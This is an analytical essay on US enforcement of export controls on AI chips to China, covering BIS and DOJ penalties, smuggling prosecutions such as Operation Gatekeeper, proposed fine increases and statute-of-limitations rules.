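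Cadence's criminal fine was 20 per cent below the statutory maximum of twice the gain. Prosecutors gave the company that discount for partial cooperation, although it had not disclosed the violations itself. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, described strong penalties as a way to "deter future wrongdoing".

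A fine that deters a company may not deter the people who make its sales. Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary hid the customer's identity from compliance officers, and employees involved in those sales received commissions for meeting quotas, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. In Becker's model, the offender both collects the gain and pays the penalty, whereas at Cadence the salespeople collected commissions and the shareholders paid the fine. A fine on the company can change the salespeople's behaviour only if it leads managers to supervise them better or pay them differently.

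Applied Materials made machines called ion implanters for SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. In September 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the company that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain goods, including the implanters. The company then moved the later stages of assembly and testing from Massachusetts to South Korea, mistakenly believing that this would make the equipment foreign-made. It completed 54 unlicensed shipments and attempted two more. BIS valued the equipment at $126,250,150, counting the two attempted shipments at their full value of $3.9 million each, and set the fine at exactly twice the total, $252,500,300. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed related investigations without taking action.

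The case also shows a weakness in basing the maximum fine on V. Applied Materials expected to lose between $112 million and $150 million in annual revenue if it stopped selling implanters to SMIC. It estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost more than $1 billion a year, roughly four times the maximum fine. A company may break the law on one sale to keep a customer for many others, and those other sales do not raise the fine. Suppose an unlawful $100 million sale preserves $250 million in later profits. Then g is at least 2.5, and a fine of twice the sale price would not deter the company even if it were certain. Applied Materials does not seem to have made such a calculation, because its compliance staff thought the shipments were legal.

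### What the yearly totals measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security and its officials have given very different penalty totals for 2025. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* puts the total at about $324 million for calendar 2025, compared with $16 million for 2024. Peters (2026), the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, told a House subcommittee that the total for fiscal 2025 was $192 million.

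| | Calendar 2024 | Calendar 2025 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million | $108.1 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million | $170.8 million |
| Total | $16 million | $324 million | $278.8 million |

Peters's $192 million consists of the civil penalties for fiscal 2025 and $84 million in criminal fines. It excludes about $87 million in forfeitures and restitution, which he gave separately and which account for most of the gap. The remaining $45 million or so arises because the figures cover different periods, since the federal fiscal year runs from October to September.

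BIS says civil penalties rose 18-fold from 2024 to 2025, though its rounded figures give about 20-fold. Most of the 2025 money came from Cadence, whose case was one of 53 administrative cases BIS completed that fiscal year. If BIS's total counts the Cadence penalty in full, that case supplied 88 per cent of the money, and the other 52 averaged about $245,000. In 2026 the Applied Materials fine alone was more than twice the previous year's civil total.

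The totals are therefore a poor guide to whether violators are more likely to be punished. Indictments are a better guide. They rose 45 per cent, from 112 in calendar 2024 to 162 in 2025, though the increase could reflect more smuggling as well as better enforcement.

### The proposal to double the multiple

In the same February 2026 testimony, Peters argued that ECRA's fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" or to make companies take compliance seriously. He compared the fixed sum of about $374,000 with about $1.2 million for arms exports. He offered to work with Congress on "the right level" but did not name one.

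The comparison is weak for AI chips because the two regimes allow the same fine on a bulk order, but it supports a higher fixed sum for small sales and paperwork violations. Peters's remark that violators take advantage of BIS's limited staff is a stronger argument, though it is as much a reason to raise p as to raise m.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5853* (2025) would raise both parts of the formula, to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value, whichever is greater. Keith Self introduced it in October 2025 with Michael McCaul, a fellow Texas Republican. Self's office says in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025) that the aim is to make violators face "real, not symbolic, consequences". Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim have introduced a companion bill, S. 4883, with the same figures (U.S. Senate, *To amend the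 Export Control Reform Act of 2018*).

| Violation | Present ceiling | Ceiling under the bills |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed export of a $2,000 part | $374,474 | $1.2 million |
| Unlicensed export of a $300,000 server | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| $100 million order in one shipment | $200 million | $400 million |
| $100 million order in 1,000 equal shipments | About $374 million | $1.2 billion |

The House bill has support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 on 22 April 2026 to send it to the full House, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In September, CSIS still described legislation to raise the fines as pending.

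Congress could also add the increase to the annual defence bill, which is how ECRA became law. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for fiscal 2027, and the House released its own version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides had not resolved everything. The Senate committee's announcement lists no individual provisions, so it does not show whether the text includes the higher export fines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has divisions for the State Department and for "Other Matters", either of which could contain an export control provision. Neither version was law on that date, and the ceiling remained at twice the transaction value.

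Even if Congress passes the increase, it will take years to show up in settlements. Both bills apply only to violations committed after enactment. BIS fined Applied Materials about three and a half years after its last violation. With the same delay, a violation in January 2027 would lead to a fine in mid-2030.

### Whether a higher ceiling would change behaviour

One objection to raising the maximum fine is that BIS rarely fines companies close to the current maximum. Seagate paid less than 14 per cent of its maximum, and Exyte at most 27 per cent. BIS could have fined Seagate another $1.9 billion and chose not to, so a ceiling of $4.4 billion might have made no difference.

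That objection was more persuasive before 2025. Applied Materials paid the full maximum. Cadence's civil penalty was slightly more than twice the value of its sales to the university, and five further violations raised the maximum it faced. Under the guidelines BIS adopted after the Seagate settlement, doubling the statutory maximum would also double the limit on the starting figure for the penalty in an egregious case.

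Under the guidelines, the bills would not change the limits on fines in cases that are not egregious, because those limits depend only on the transaction value. A careless company would therefore usually see no change unless BIS rewrote the guidelines again, which weakens the complaint that heavier fines would punish honest mistakes. In an egregious case over a $10 million sale, the limit would rise to $20 million with disclosure and $40 million without it.

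But BIS decides which cases are egregious, and one company that misread the rules, Applied Materials, has already paid the maximum. Under the bills, it could have owed $505 million. Its mistake was not entirely innocent. The company had applied for licences to send SMIC this kind of equipment, and it shipped from South Korea while still waiting for answers. The day after BIS's letter, a manager wrote that the company needed to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. Still, BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the law. A larger fine does not help anyone read a rule correctly, though it can persuade a company to pay for better legal advice or to turn away lawful customers who look risky.

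Government advice would reduce that cost. CSIS finds that official training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that it answered 35,516 inquiries from exporters in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. Both can be true, since companies may ask more questions when they receive less training. On the day it approved the higher fines, the House committee also voted 39 to 5 to approve a bill to help companies comply.

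A larger maximum could also make companies more willing to report their own violations. If a company's failure to report makes an ordinary violation egregious, reporting would carry the lower expected fine whenever the chance of detection was above one in eight, compared with one in four under the current maximum. This again assumes that BIS sets fines at the guideline limits.

The remaining question is whether to focus on heavier fines or on catching more violators. In Becker's formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught. Congress can double the fine at almost no cost, while doubling the chance of being caught requires more investigators and inspections. This is the classic economic argument for high fines. But real offenders seem to respond to the two differently. Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research mainly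 on ordinary crime, found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters than that its severity does.

Studies of companies offer more evidence that fines deter. Shimshack and Ward, in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), found that an additional fine for water pollution at American pulp and paper mills reduced the rate of violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation for toughness, which influenced mills it had not fined. Sanctions without a monetary penalty had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that companies notice when a regulator fines others in their state. But mills must regularly report their own discharges, so the regulator can usually see a violation, whereas smugglers depend on hiding theirs. *What Works?* (2016), a review of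 studies of corporate crime by Schell-Busey and colleagues, found the clearest effects where authorities combined several measures instead of relying on punishment alone.

The House committee took a similar approach in April. Along with the higher fines, it approved bills to station more export control officers abroad and to reward whistleblowers. Both measures would raise the chance that violators are caught.

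The break-even table shows that the deterrent effect of larger fines depends on how likely BIS is to impose them. For a seller with a 10 per cent gain, raising the maximum fine from twice to four times the transaction's value deters the violation only if the chance of a maximum fine is between 2.5 and 5 per cent. Below that range the violation is still profitable, and above it the present ceiling is already enough. A reseller who gains 50 per cent would still profit from breaking the law under the higher ceiling unless BIS caught and fined more than one shipment in eight.

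## Criminal prosecution and the sanctions beyond a fine

The owner of a shell company can leave a fine unpaid if the company has no money, but he would have to serve a prison sentence himself. ECRA's criminal clause in the U.S. Code covers anyone who "willfully" commits a violation, attempts or conspires to commit one, or helps someone else do so. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, even for an attempt that fails at the port.

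Prosecutors usually add other charges.

| Charge | Conduct | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA violation | Wilfully breaking the export rules, or conspiring to | 20 years |
| Money laundering | Among other things, moving money into or out of the US to promote a crime | 20 years |
| Smuggling | Sending goods out of the US contrary to law | 10 years |
| General conspiracy | Agreeing to commit any federal crime and taking a step towards it | 5 years |
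| False statements | Lying to federal officials or in an export filing | 5 years |

The money laundering charge suits chip smuggling well because a payment from abroad that promotes a smuggling offence can be a crime even if the money came from a lawful business. A Chinese buyer's transfer to an American front company can therefore double the potential punishment its owner faces. The $1 million limit on criminal fines does not always apply, because general sentencing law allows a court to impose a fine of twice the gain from the offence instead.

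### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper is a federal investigation in the Southern District of Texas into a ring that bought Nvidia chips inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. KEDT (2025) reported that the local US attorney called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case.

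The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from court documents. Hsu bought his chips from Lenovo, which sells Nvidia hardware from a distribution centre in North Carolina. In October 2024 he paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in November and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

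Hsu's next order was five times as large. On 15 January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a $1.5 million deposit on 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips, which cost $55.6 million in total. This time he named a Thai AI company as the end user. BIS agents detained the first shipment, of 32 boards, in Atlanta in February.

The ring then switched to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT business, used a group chat to direct workers there to cover Nvidia's name with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Investigators found five such shipments, which were described as "adapters" when they left for Canada and probably went on to China.

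In May 2025 a tip led BIS to a warehouse in New Jersey. BIS sent in an undercover agent and then quietly removed the chips, and the smugglers concluded that thieves had taken them. On 20 May someone linked to Fortune Global offered the agent $1 million for their return. Prosecutors say Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, organised a team to check the goods first. The team opened the boxes on 27 May in front of surveillance cameras, and an associate wired the ransom to a government-controlled account. When three lorries came for the chips the next day, agents detained the goods.

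Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Yuan faces up to 20 years because prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate ECRA. Gong faces up to 10 because he is charged with conspiring to smuggle, although the relabelling he allegedly ran was central to the scheme. Hsu faces up to 10 years for smuggling and up to five on the export charge, according to Covering Katy News, and has agreed to cooperate, which could shorten his term. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

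A policy change has complicated the trial of Gong and Yuan. On 8 December 2025, hours after prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to vetted Chinese customers. Defence lawyers argued that records of Trump's deliberations might help prove their client's innocence. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House communications, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He withdrew the order on 15 June 2026, the day the trial was due to start, but postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

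The new policy looks weak as a legal defence. The chips still needed a licence in the spring of 2025, and an announcement in December cannot have affected what the defendants believed in May. The policy may have more influence on jurors, who could wonder why the government is prosecuting men for selling a chip that it now lets Nvidia sell.

### The Florida case

The case in the Middle District of Florida involves fewer chips. Agents arrested Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen on 19 November 2025 in Florida, Alabama and California, Fortune (2025) reported. Prosecutors allege that the four conspired from September 2023 to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that Ho and Li controlled. Janford never took part in a property deal, according to WCBM's *Four Charged in US–China Scheme to Illegally Export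 Advanced NVIDIA AI Chips*. Raymond allegedly supplied the chips through his electronics company in Alabama.

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the ring exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, that agents stopped a further shipment of 50 H200s, and that payments from China totaled $3.89 million. The Justice Department brought export, smuggling and money laundering charges, so a defendant convicted on several counts could in theory face far more than 20 years in prison.

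### Proving wilfulness

In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a licence, the Supreme Court held that to act wilfully a defendant must know his conduct is unlawful but need not know which law he is breaking. Federal appeals courts have generally read export statutes the same way. A broker who has never heard of class 3A090 can still be guilty if he knew he was not allowed to send the chips to China.

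Concealment is often the best evidence of that knowledge. A reseller of genuine Nvidia hardware has a commercial reason to leave Nvidia's name on it. Covering the name and describing boards worth about $180,000 each as adapters makes sense mainly as a way to get past inspectors. Yuan allegedly agreed that his team would avoid saying the goods were going to China, and allegedly discussed what story to tell officials after they detained equipment. In Florida, US Attorney Gregory Kehoe asked what a realty company was doing "sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand", according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*.

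Messages can be even more direct evidence of knowledge. In a Los Angeles case against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, agents searched the office of ALX Solutions and seized the defendants' phones. The Justice Department says the phones contained messages about routing controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law. If a jury accepts that reading, the messages show that the senders knew where the chips were going and that the law forbade it.

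A manufacturer that failed to ask questions leaves much less evidence of this kind. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Hsu's lies are evidence against him, but they also support Lenovo's account, since he would have had little need to deceive a willing accomplice. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether Lenovo should have checked the customer more carefully. Even if it should have, carelessness can support a civil penalty but not a conviction under ECRA.

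Deliberate ignorance is a harder case. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court said that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Suspecting a reseller and never asking may be enough for "knowledge" in a civil case, but a prosecutor would want more, such as an email telling staff not to ask. Companies sometimes leave evidence of active steps, as when staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary hid their customer's identity.

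### Sentences so far

Courts are only beginning to sentence defendants in AI chip export cases. On 12 June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The maximum under ECRA is 20 years. The extra day makes the defendant eligible for early release, because federal inmates can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence exceeds one year. With full credit, the defendant would serve about ten months.

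Other defendants have longer to wait. Greg Lui's case in Los Angeles began only in October 2026, when agents arrested him on three counts, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Willy Sun, a broker in the Super Micro server case, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists his sentencing for September 2027.

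Sentences in older export cases were also well below the maximum. Engineer Yi-Chi Shih schemed to obtain integrated circuits with military applications, which went to China. A seven-week trial ended in convictions on many counts, and he received 63 months in prison and a $300,000 fine, according to the Justice Department. His associate Kiet Mai pleaded guilty to one count of smuggling and received 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine. A Florida judge sentenced Ge Songtao to three and a half years for trying to export military raiding boats to China, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced To More Than Three Years In Federal Prison*.

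ECRA's 20-year maximum is a poor guide to actual sentences because judges start from the advisory federal sentencing guidelines. In the 2024 edition, evading national security export controls puts a first offender in a range of 63 to 78 months. The usual reduction for pleading guilty lowers that to 46 to 57 months, and cooperation can lower it further. A broker should therefore expect about four or five years if convicted, and perhaps much less. Raising the statutory maximum would change little unless the guidelines changed too.

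### Denial orders, the Entity List and forfeiture

The clearest evidence that a denial order can hurt an established manufacturer more than a fine comes from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In April 2018 BIS activated a suspended denial order because ZTE had made false statements about disciplining staff involved in earlier violations. Cut off from American chips and software, ZTE announced within weeks that it had stopped its main operations. It then agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to have the order lifted, so access to American goods was evidently worth more to it than that.

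The same order means little to a front company like Hao Global, which the US attorney described as having "virtually no assets or resources". Such a company never planned to have the future trade that the order would take away, and its owners could register another company under a new name. The government can extend a denial that follows a conviction to related persons, as PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4819* explains, but BIS has to find the new company first. The government can also revoke any export licence in which the convicted person has an interest.

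Temporary denial orders are faster because they do not depend on a conviction or a settlement. The Bureau of Industry and Security can renew one for up to a year, instead of the usual 180 days, if the bureau shows a pattern of repeated or continuous violations. An order can stop a reseller from making further shipments while investigators are still tracing an earlier one.

BIS can also add a foreign company to the Entity List without a criminal conviction. In Shih's case, it listed a Beijing company that had financed his business, citing activities contrary to US national security and foreign policy interests, according to the Justice Department. Exporters who screen the company's name will find the listing, but a buyer can evade it more easily if it can act through an unlisted company. Fortune Global's registered owner is one individual, but website records and a supplier's filings link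 it to Shengda, a Shenzhen data-centre logistics company. An exporter who checked only registered ownership would have missed that link.

Forfeiture hurts a front company more, because the goods may be the most valuable things it has. ECRA requires a convicted person to give up property used in the violation or gained from it, and agents can seize chips long before a trial. Suppose a smuggler spends V on servers and would gain g times V by delivering them. If agents seize a share s of his shipments, his average result per shipment is

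(1 − s)gV − sV

and he loses money once s exceeds g/(1 + g). With a 50 per cent gain, that happens when agents take more than one shipment in three. With a 10 per cent gain, one in 11 is enough. Unlike a fine, seizure works even if the smuggler has no other money, because he has already paid for the goods.

In Gatekeeper, agents seized more than $50 million of chips, equivalent to about 31 per cent of what Hsu and others exported or tried to export. That is slightly less than the break-even share for a 50 per cent gain, even though investigators broke up the ring. Much of the money had also come from China, so the buyers probably bore part of the loss.

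### When companies report themselves

The Justice Department is now more lenient towards companies that disclose export crimes. On 10 March 2026 it issued its first department-wide policy on corporate self-disclosure, which covers all corporate crime except antitrust violations (DLA Piper, *DOJ National Security Division issues guidance on voluntary self-disclosures*, 2026). The National Security Division, which handles export cases, previously had its own policy. It had long offered less leniency because it considered these offences uniquely serious (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, 2026).

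Under the old policy, a company that met the conditions could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to bring charges if the company keeps certain promises. The presumed outcome is now a declination, meaning prosecutors decide not to charge the company. Abrams, a lawyer at Steptoe, calls this materially more favourable. To qualify, a company must come forward voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix the problem promptly. It must also report to the right office, because a disclosure made only to BIS generally earns no credit from prosecutors, according to Particle.news' *DOJ Reaffirms NSD as Gatekeeper for National‑Security Disclosures*.

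The law firm Fox Rothschild reports that Bosch received the division's first declination under the new policy on 17 June 2026, over its shipments to Huawei. Bosch still had to pay its civil fine. Cadence, which had not disclosed its violations, had to plead guilty as well. The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of disclosure.

Declinations were rare under the earlier policy. The division's 2025 decision not to prosecute a NASA contractor that had reported an employee's export violations was only the second, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If declinations become routine, more companies may report violations by their own salespeople. The current policy does not help front companies whose whole business is smuggling, and it does not protect the individuals who broke the law.

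### Suspects and evidence abroad

American prosecutors can indict a person in Shenzhen but have almost no way to bring him to trial. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens. The United States suspended its extradition agreement with Hong Kong in 2020 and has no treaty with Taiwan. Prosecutors say Steven Chang, a former Super Micro manager charged in the server case, remains at large in Taiwan. An indictment still makes travel risky for the person charged.

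Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have extradition treaties with the United States. But extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and selling an American server to a Chinese company may not break any local law. Extradition can take years even from a close ally. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at US request in December 2018, and she was still fighting extradition when US prosecutors made a deal with her in September 2021.

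Records abroad are almost as hard to obtain as suspects, because prosecutors usually have to ask a foreign government for bank statements, company files and witness interviews. Chinese law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. In Gatekeeper, by contrast, agents could watch an American warehouse, question its workers and pose as one of the people holding the chips. Prosecutors still could not reach the Chinese companies that paid for the chips, and The Wire China notes that several other participants were not charged.

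The brokers prosecuted in US courts are therefore not a representative sample of the trade. They worked where US agents could search and arrest them, while a ring that buys its servers in Malaysia may never appear in these cases. Cases against large foreign companies can also move slowly. In April 2026 a Brooklyn judge delayed Huawei's racketeering trial from June to September, when the prosecution was already seven years old (Bishop, 2026, *Huawei's Long-Awaited NY RICO Trial Moved To Fall*). Prosecutors who wait for foreign records before seeking an indictment also risk missing the legal deadline for bringing charges.

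## The five-year limit on bringing a case

The government normally has five years from a violation to start a case, whether it seeks a fine or a conviction. ECRA sets no time limit, so two general federal statutes apply. Under 28 U.S.C. 2462, an agency must begin a civil penalty proceeding within five years of when its claim "first accrued". Under 18 U.S.C. 3282, prosecutors must charge a crime within five years of the offence, and an arrest alone does not meet that deadline. The charge can be a grand jury's indictment or an information, which is a formal charge that prosecutors file themselves.

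The civil limit covers more than fines, because the statute refers to penalties "pecuniary or otherwise". In *Johnson v. SEC* (1996), a federal appeals court applied the limit to a brokerage manager's suspension. It probably also covers a denial order that BIS imposes as punishment, but probably not a temporary denial order, because the purpose of that order is to prevent further violations.

### When the five years begin

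A civil claim accrues on the date of the violation, even if the government could not have known about it. The Supreme Court settled this in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), a case about a fund adviser accused of secretly letting one client trade in ways that harmed other investors. The trading ended in 2002 and the SEC sued in 2008. The SEC argued that the five years should start when it discovered the fraud, and all nine justices disagreed. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that discovery rules protect victims who don't yet know they have been harmed, whereas the SEC's job is to look for fraud and it has legal powers to help it do so. He added that courts would struggle to decide when a large agency should have known about a fraud.

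The same statute governs BIS's penalties, so BIS has no more time to bring a case over a sale hidden behind a shell company than over one made openly. *Gabelli* left open one possible exception, for defendants who take further steps to conceal a violation. The SEC had dropped the argument that such defendants should lose the protection of the deadline, so the Court did not rule on it. BIS could try that argument against a reseller who forged delivery records after an investigator's visit.

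Each shipment has its own deadline. If a reseller sends one server a month to China for three years, the deadline for bringing a case over the first shipment passes about three years before the deadline for the last. Later dealings with the same goods can also be violations, because the EAR forbids anyone to service, store or resell an item they know was exported illegally. An engineer who knowingly repairs a smuggled server in 2028 could face charges until 2033, long after the deadline for the original sale has passed.

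For a conspiracy, the period usually runs from the last act that any member took to advance the plan. Prosecutors can charge a ring for a scheme that began seven years ago if it was still shipping chips last year. For a member who withdraws, the five years run from the day he leaves. In *Grunewald v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that later acts of concealment do not count unless hiding the crime was part of the original agreement.

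### What stops the clock

| Event | Civil penalty | Criminal charge |
|---|---|---|
| BIS files a formal charging letter | Stops the clock | No effect |
| Indictment or information | No effect | Stops the clock, even if the defendant is abroad |
| Signed tolling agreement | Pauses it for the agreed time | Pauses it for the agreed time |
| Court order while prosecutors seek foreign evidence | No effect | Pauses it for up to three years |
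| Suspect flees | No specific rule | The clock does not run |

A *proposed* charging letter does not stop the five-year period from running. If settlement talks are likely to last beyond the deadline, BIS asks the company for a tolling agreement. Under the penalty guidelines, signing one counts as cooperation and can lower the fine, while refusing does not count against the company. BIS can also require a tolling agreement before extending the 180-day deadline for a voluntary self-disclosure. Most companies have good reason to sign because BIS can respond to a refusal by publicly filing every available charge, but a smuggler who hopes investigators will run out of time has no reason to agree.

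Prosecutors who need records from abroad can send an official request to the foreign government and ask a federal judge to suspend the five-year limit under 18 U.S.C. 3292. The suspension starts on the date of the request and ends when the foreign authority takes final action on it, up to a maximum of three years in total. If China never answers, prosecutors can get the full three years, which gives them eight years to indict. They must apply before they indict, and at least one appeals court has required them to apply before the original five years run out. BIS has no equivalent way to suspend the limit in civil cases.

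Under 18 U.S.C. 3290, the criminal time limit does not apply to a person "fleeing from justice". Most federal courts require proof that the suspect meant to avoid arrest or prosecution, so a buyer who has always lived in Shenzhen is not a fugitive merely because he stays there. If prosecutors indict him in time, under seal if necessary, they don't need the fugitive rule, and no limitation period prevents them from trying him if he arrives in the United States 15 years later.

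The civil statute bars a late case only if, within the same five years, "the offender or the property is found within the United States". In *SEC v. Straub* (2013), a federal judge in New York read those words literally and held that the five-year period had not run for Hungarian executives who had been outside the country. If other courts agree, the government may have no deadline for bringing a civil case against a Malaysian reseller who never visits the United States.

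In the 1980s, two appeals courts disagreed about when the five-year limit on suing to collect a fine begins, in cases under an earlier export statute. One counted from the violation (*United States v. Core Laboratories*, 1985) and the other from the final penalty order (*United States v. Meyer*, 1987). Under the first approach, taken by the appeals court that covers Texas, a company could escape payment by fighting a BIS case for long enough.

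### Ten years for sanctions, five for chips

Until April 2024, the same five-year limit applied to sanctions and export controls. Congress then doubled it to ten years for violations of the main sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and of an older statute behind the Cuba embargo. Congress made the change in a short provision of a foreign aid package, in a section aimed at fentanyl traffickers, according to Sidley's *U.S. HR 815 Doubles the Statute of Limitations for Sanctions Violations*. The limit stayed at five years for ECRA and the arms export statute, as Braverman and Wong (2024) point out in *Congress Doubles Statute of Limitations for Many Sanctions Violations*.

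Timing explains much of the split. The previous export control statute lapsed in 2001, and for most of the next 17 years presidents kept the EAR in force under the emergency powers act. If Congress had not passed ECRA in 2018, the 2024 extension would probably have covered AI chips. The extension does cover some export violations that still fall under the emergency powers act, and Sidley gives missile, chemical and biological weapons proliferation as examples.

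This difference is hard to justify by the seriousness of the offence. Suppose a distributor sells identical servers to two Chinese companies, one under Treasury sanctions and the other an ordinary cloud provider. The government has ten years to punish the first sale as a sanctions violation and five to punish the second, even though both servers may be used to train the same model.

### When the first chip violations expire

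BIS's first AI chip controls took effect on 21 October 2022, two weeks after their release. The table shows the last date for charging an unlicensed shipment made that day.

| What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Nothing stops the clock | October 2027 |
| The company signs a one-year tolling agreement | October 2028 |
| A judge gives prosecutors the full three years for foreign evidence | October 2030 |
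| Congress extends the limit to ten years before October 2027, and the extension covers earlier violations | October 2032 |

At the end of 2026, the five-year limit has not expired for any violation of those controls. From October 2027, it will start to expire day by day, beginning with the oldest violations.

### What five more years could add

A simple model gives a sense of how much the limit could matter. Suppose that hidden violations come to light at a constant rate of h per year, and that investigators need b years to turn a discovery into a charge. With a limit of L years, they must discover the violation in the first L − b years, so

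share of violations charged in time = 1 − e^(−h(L − b))

If h = 0.1, just under 10 per cent of the remaining hidden violations surface each year. With b = 3, the window for discovery is two years under a five-year limit and seven years under a ten-year limit. The government then charges about 18 per cent of violations in time under the five-year limit and about 50 per cent under the ten-year limit. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the true discovery rate.

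| Discovery rate (h) | Years to build a case (b) | Charged under five years | Charged under ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 18% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 33% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 70% | 93% |

On the first row's assumptions, BIS would have to discover violations three and a half times as fast to reach 50 per cent without a change in the law. The difference could also affect deterrence. A reseller who gains 50 per cent on a sale breaks even on average if the chance of a maximum fine is one in four, so smuggling is profitable at 18 per cent and loses money at 50. This comparison somewhat overstates the deterrent effect of the longer limit, because a later fine costs the seller less. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a fine nine years after the sale costs about 64 per cent of its face value.

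A longer limit would also make it riskier for companies to stay silent about violations they find themselves. Braverman and Wong report that some companies chose to "lie low" and gamble that five years would pass without discovery. In the model, the chance of a charge under the present limit is 18 per cent. That is below the 25 per cent at which reporting becomes worthwhile if silence would make the case egregious, which may help explain the gamble.

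Assuming a constant discovery rate probably overstates how much the extension would help. Smuggled chips are easiest to find while they are moving, as when a tip led BIS to the Gatekeeper warehouse in New Jersey. Later, shell companies dissolve and people forget. Using the first row's figures, the extension would add no cases if BIS discovered nothing after the second year.

The model also assumes that BIS has enough investigators to pursue every discovery. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has argued that the bureau has more cases and leads than it can handle, according to Torres Trade Law. If 100 good leads arrive each year and BIS has staff for 60, it will eventually drop about 40 a year under either limit, though a longer limit gives it more choice about which to drop. The 370 additional enforcement positions the administration has requested would address that shortage more directly.

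### How long the main cases took

| Case | Conduct | Outcome | Time from first violation | Time from last violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | August 2020 to September 2021 | Settled April 2023 | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |
| Cadence | 2015 to 2021 | Settled July 2025 | About 10 years | About 4 years |
| Applied Materials | After September 2020 to mid-2022 | Settled February 2026 | Up to 5.4 years | About 3.5 years |
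| Teledyne FLIR | 2017 to 2024 | Settled February 2026 | 8 to 9 years | 1 to 2 years |
| Hsu (Operation Gatekeeper) | October 2024 to May 2025 | Pleaded guilty October 2025 | 1 year | 5 months |
| Geng and Yang (Los Angeles) | Allegedly October 2022 to July 2025 | Arrested August 2025 | 2.8 years | 1 month |

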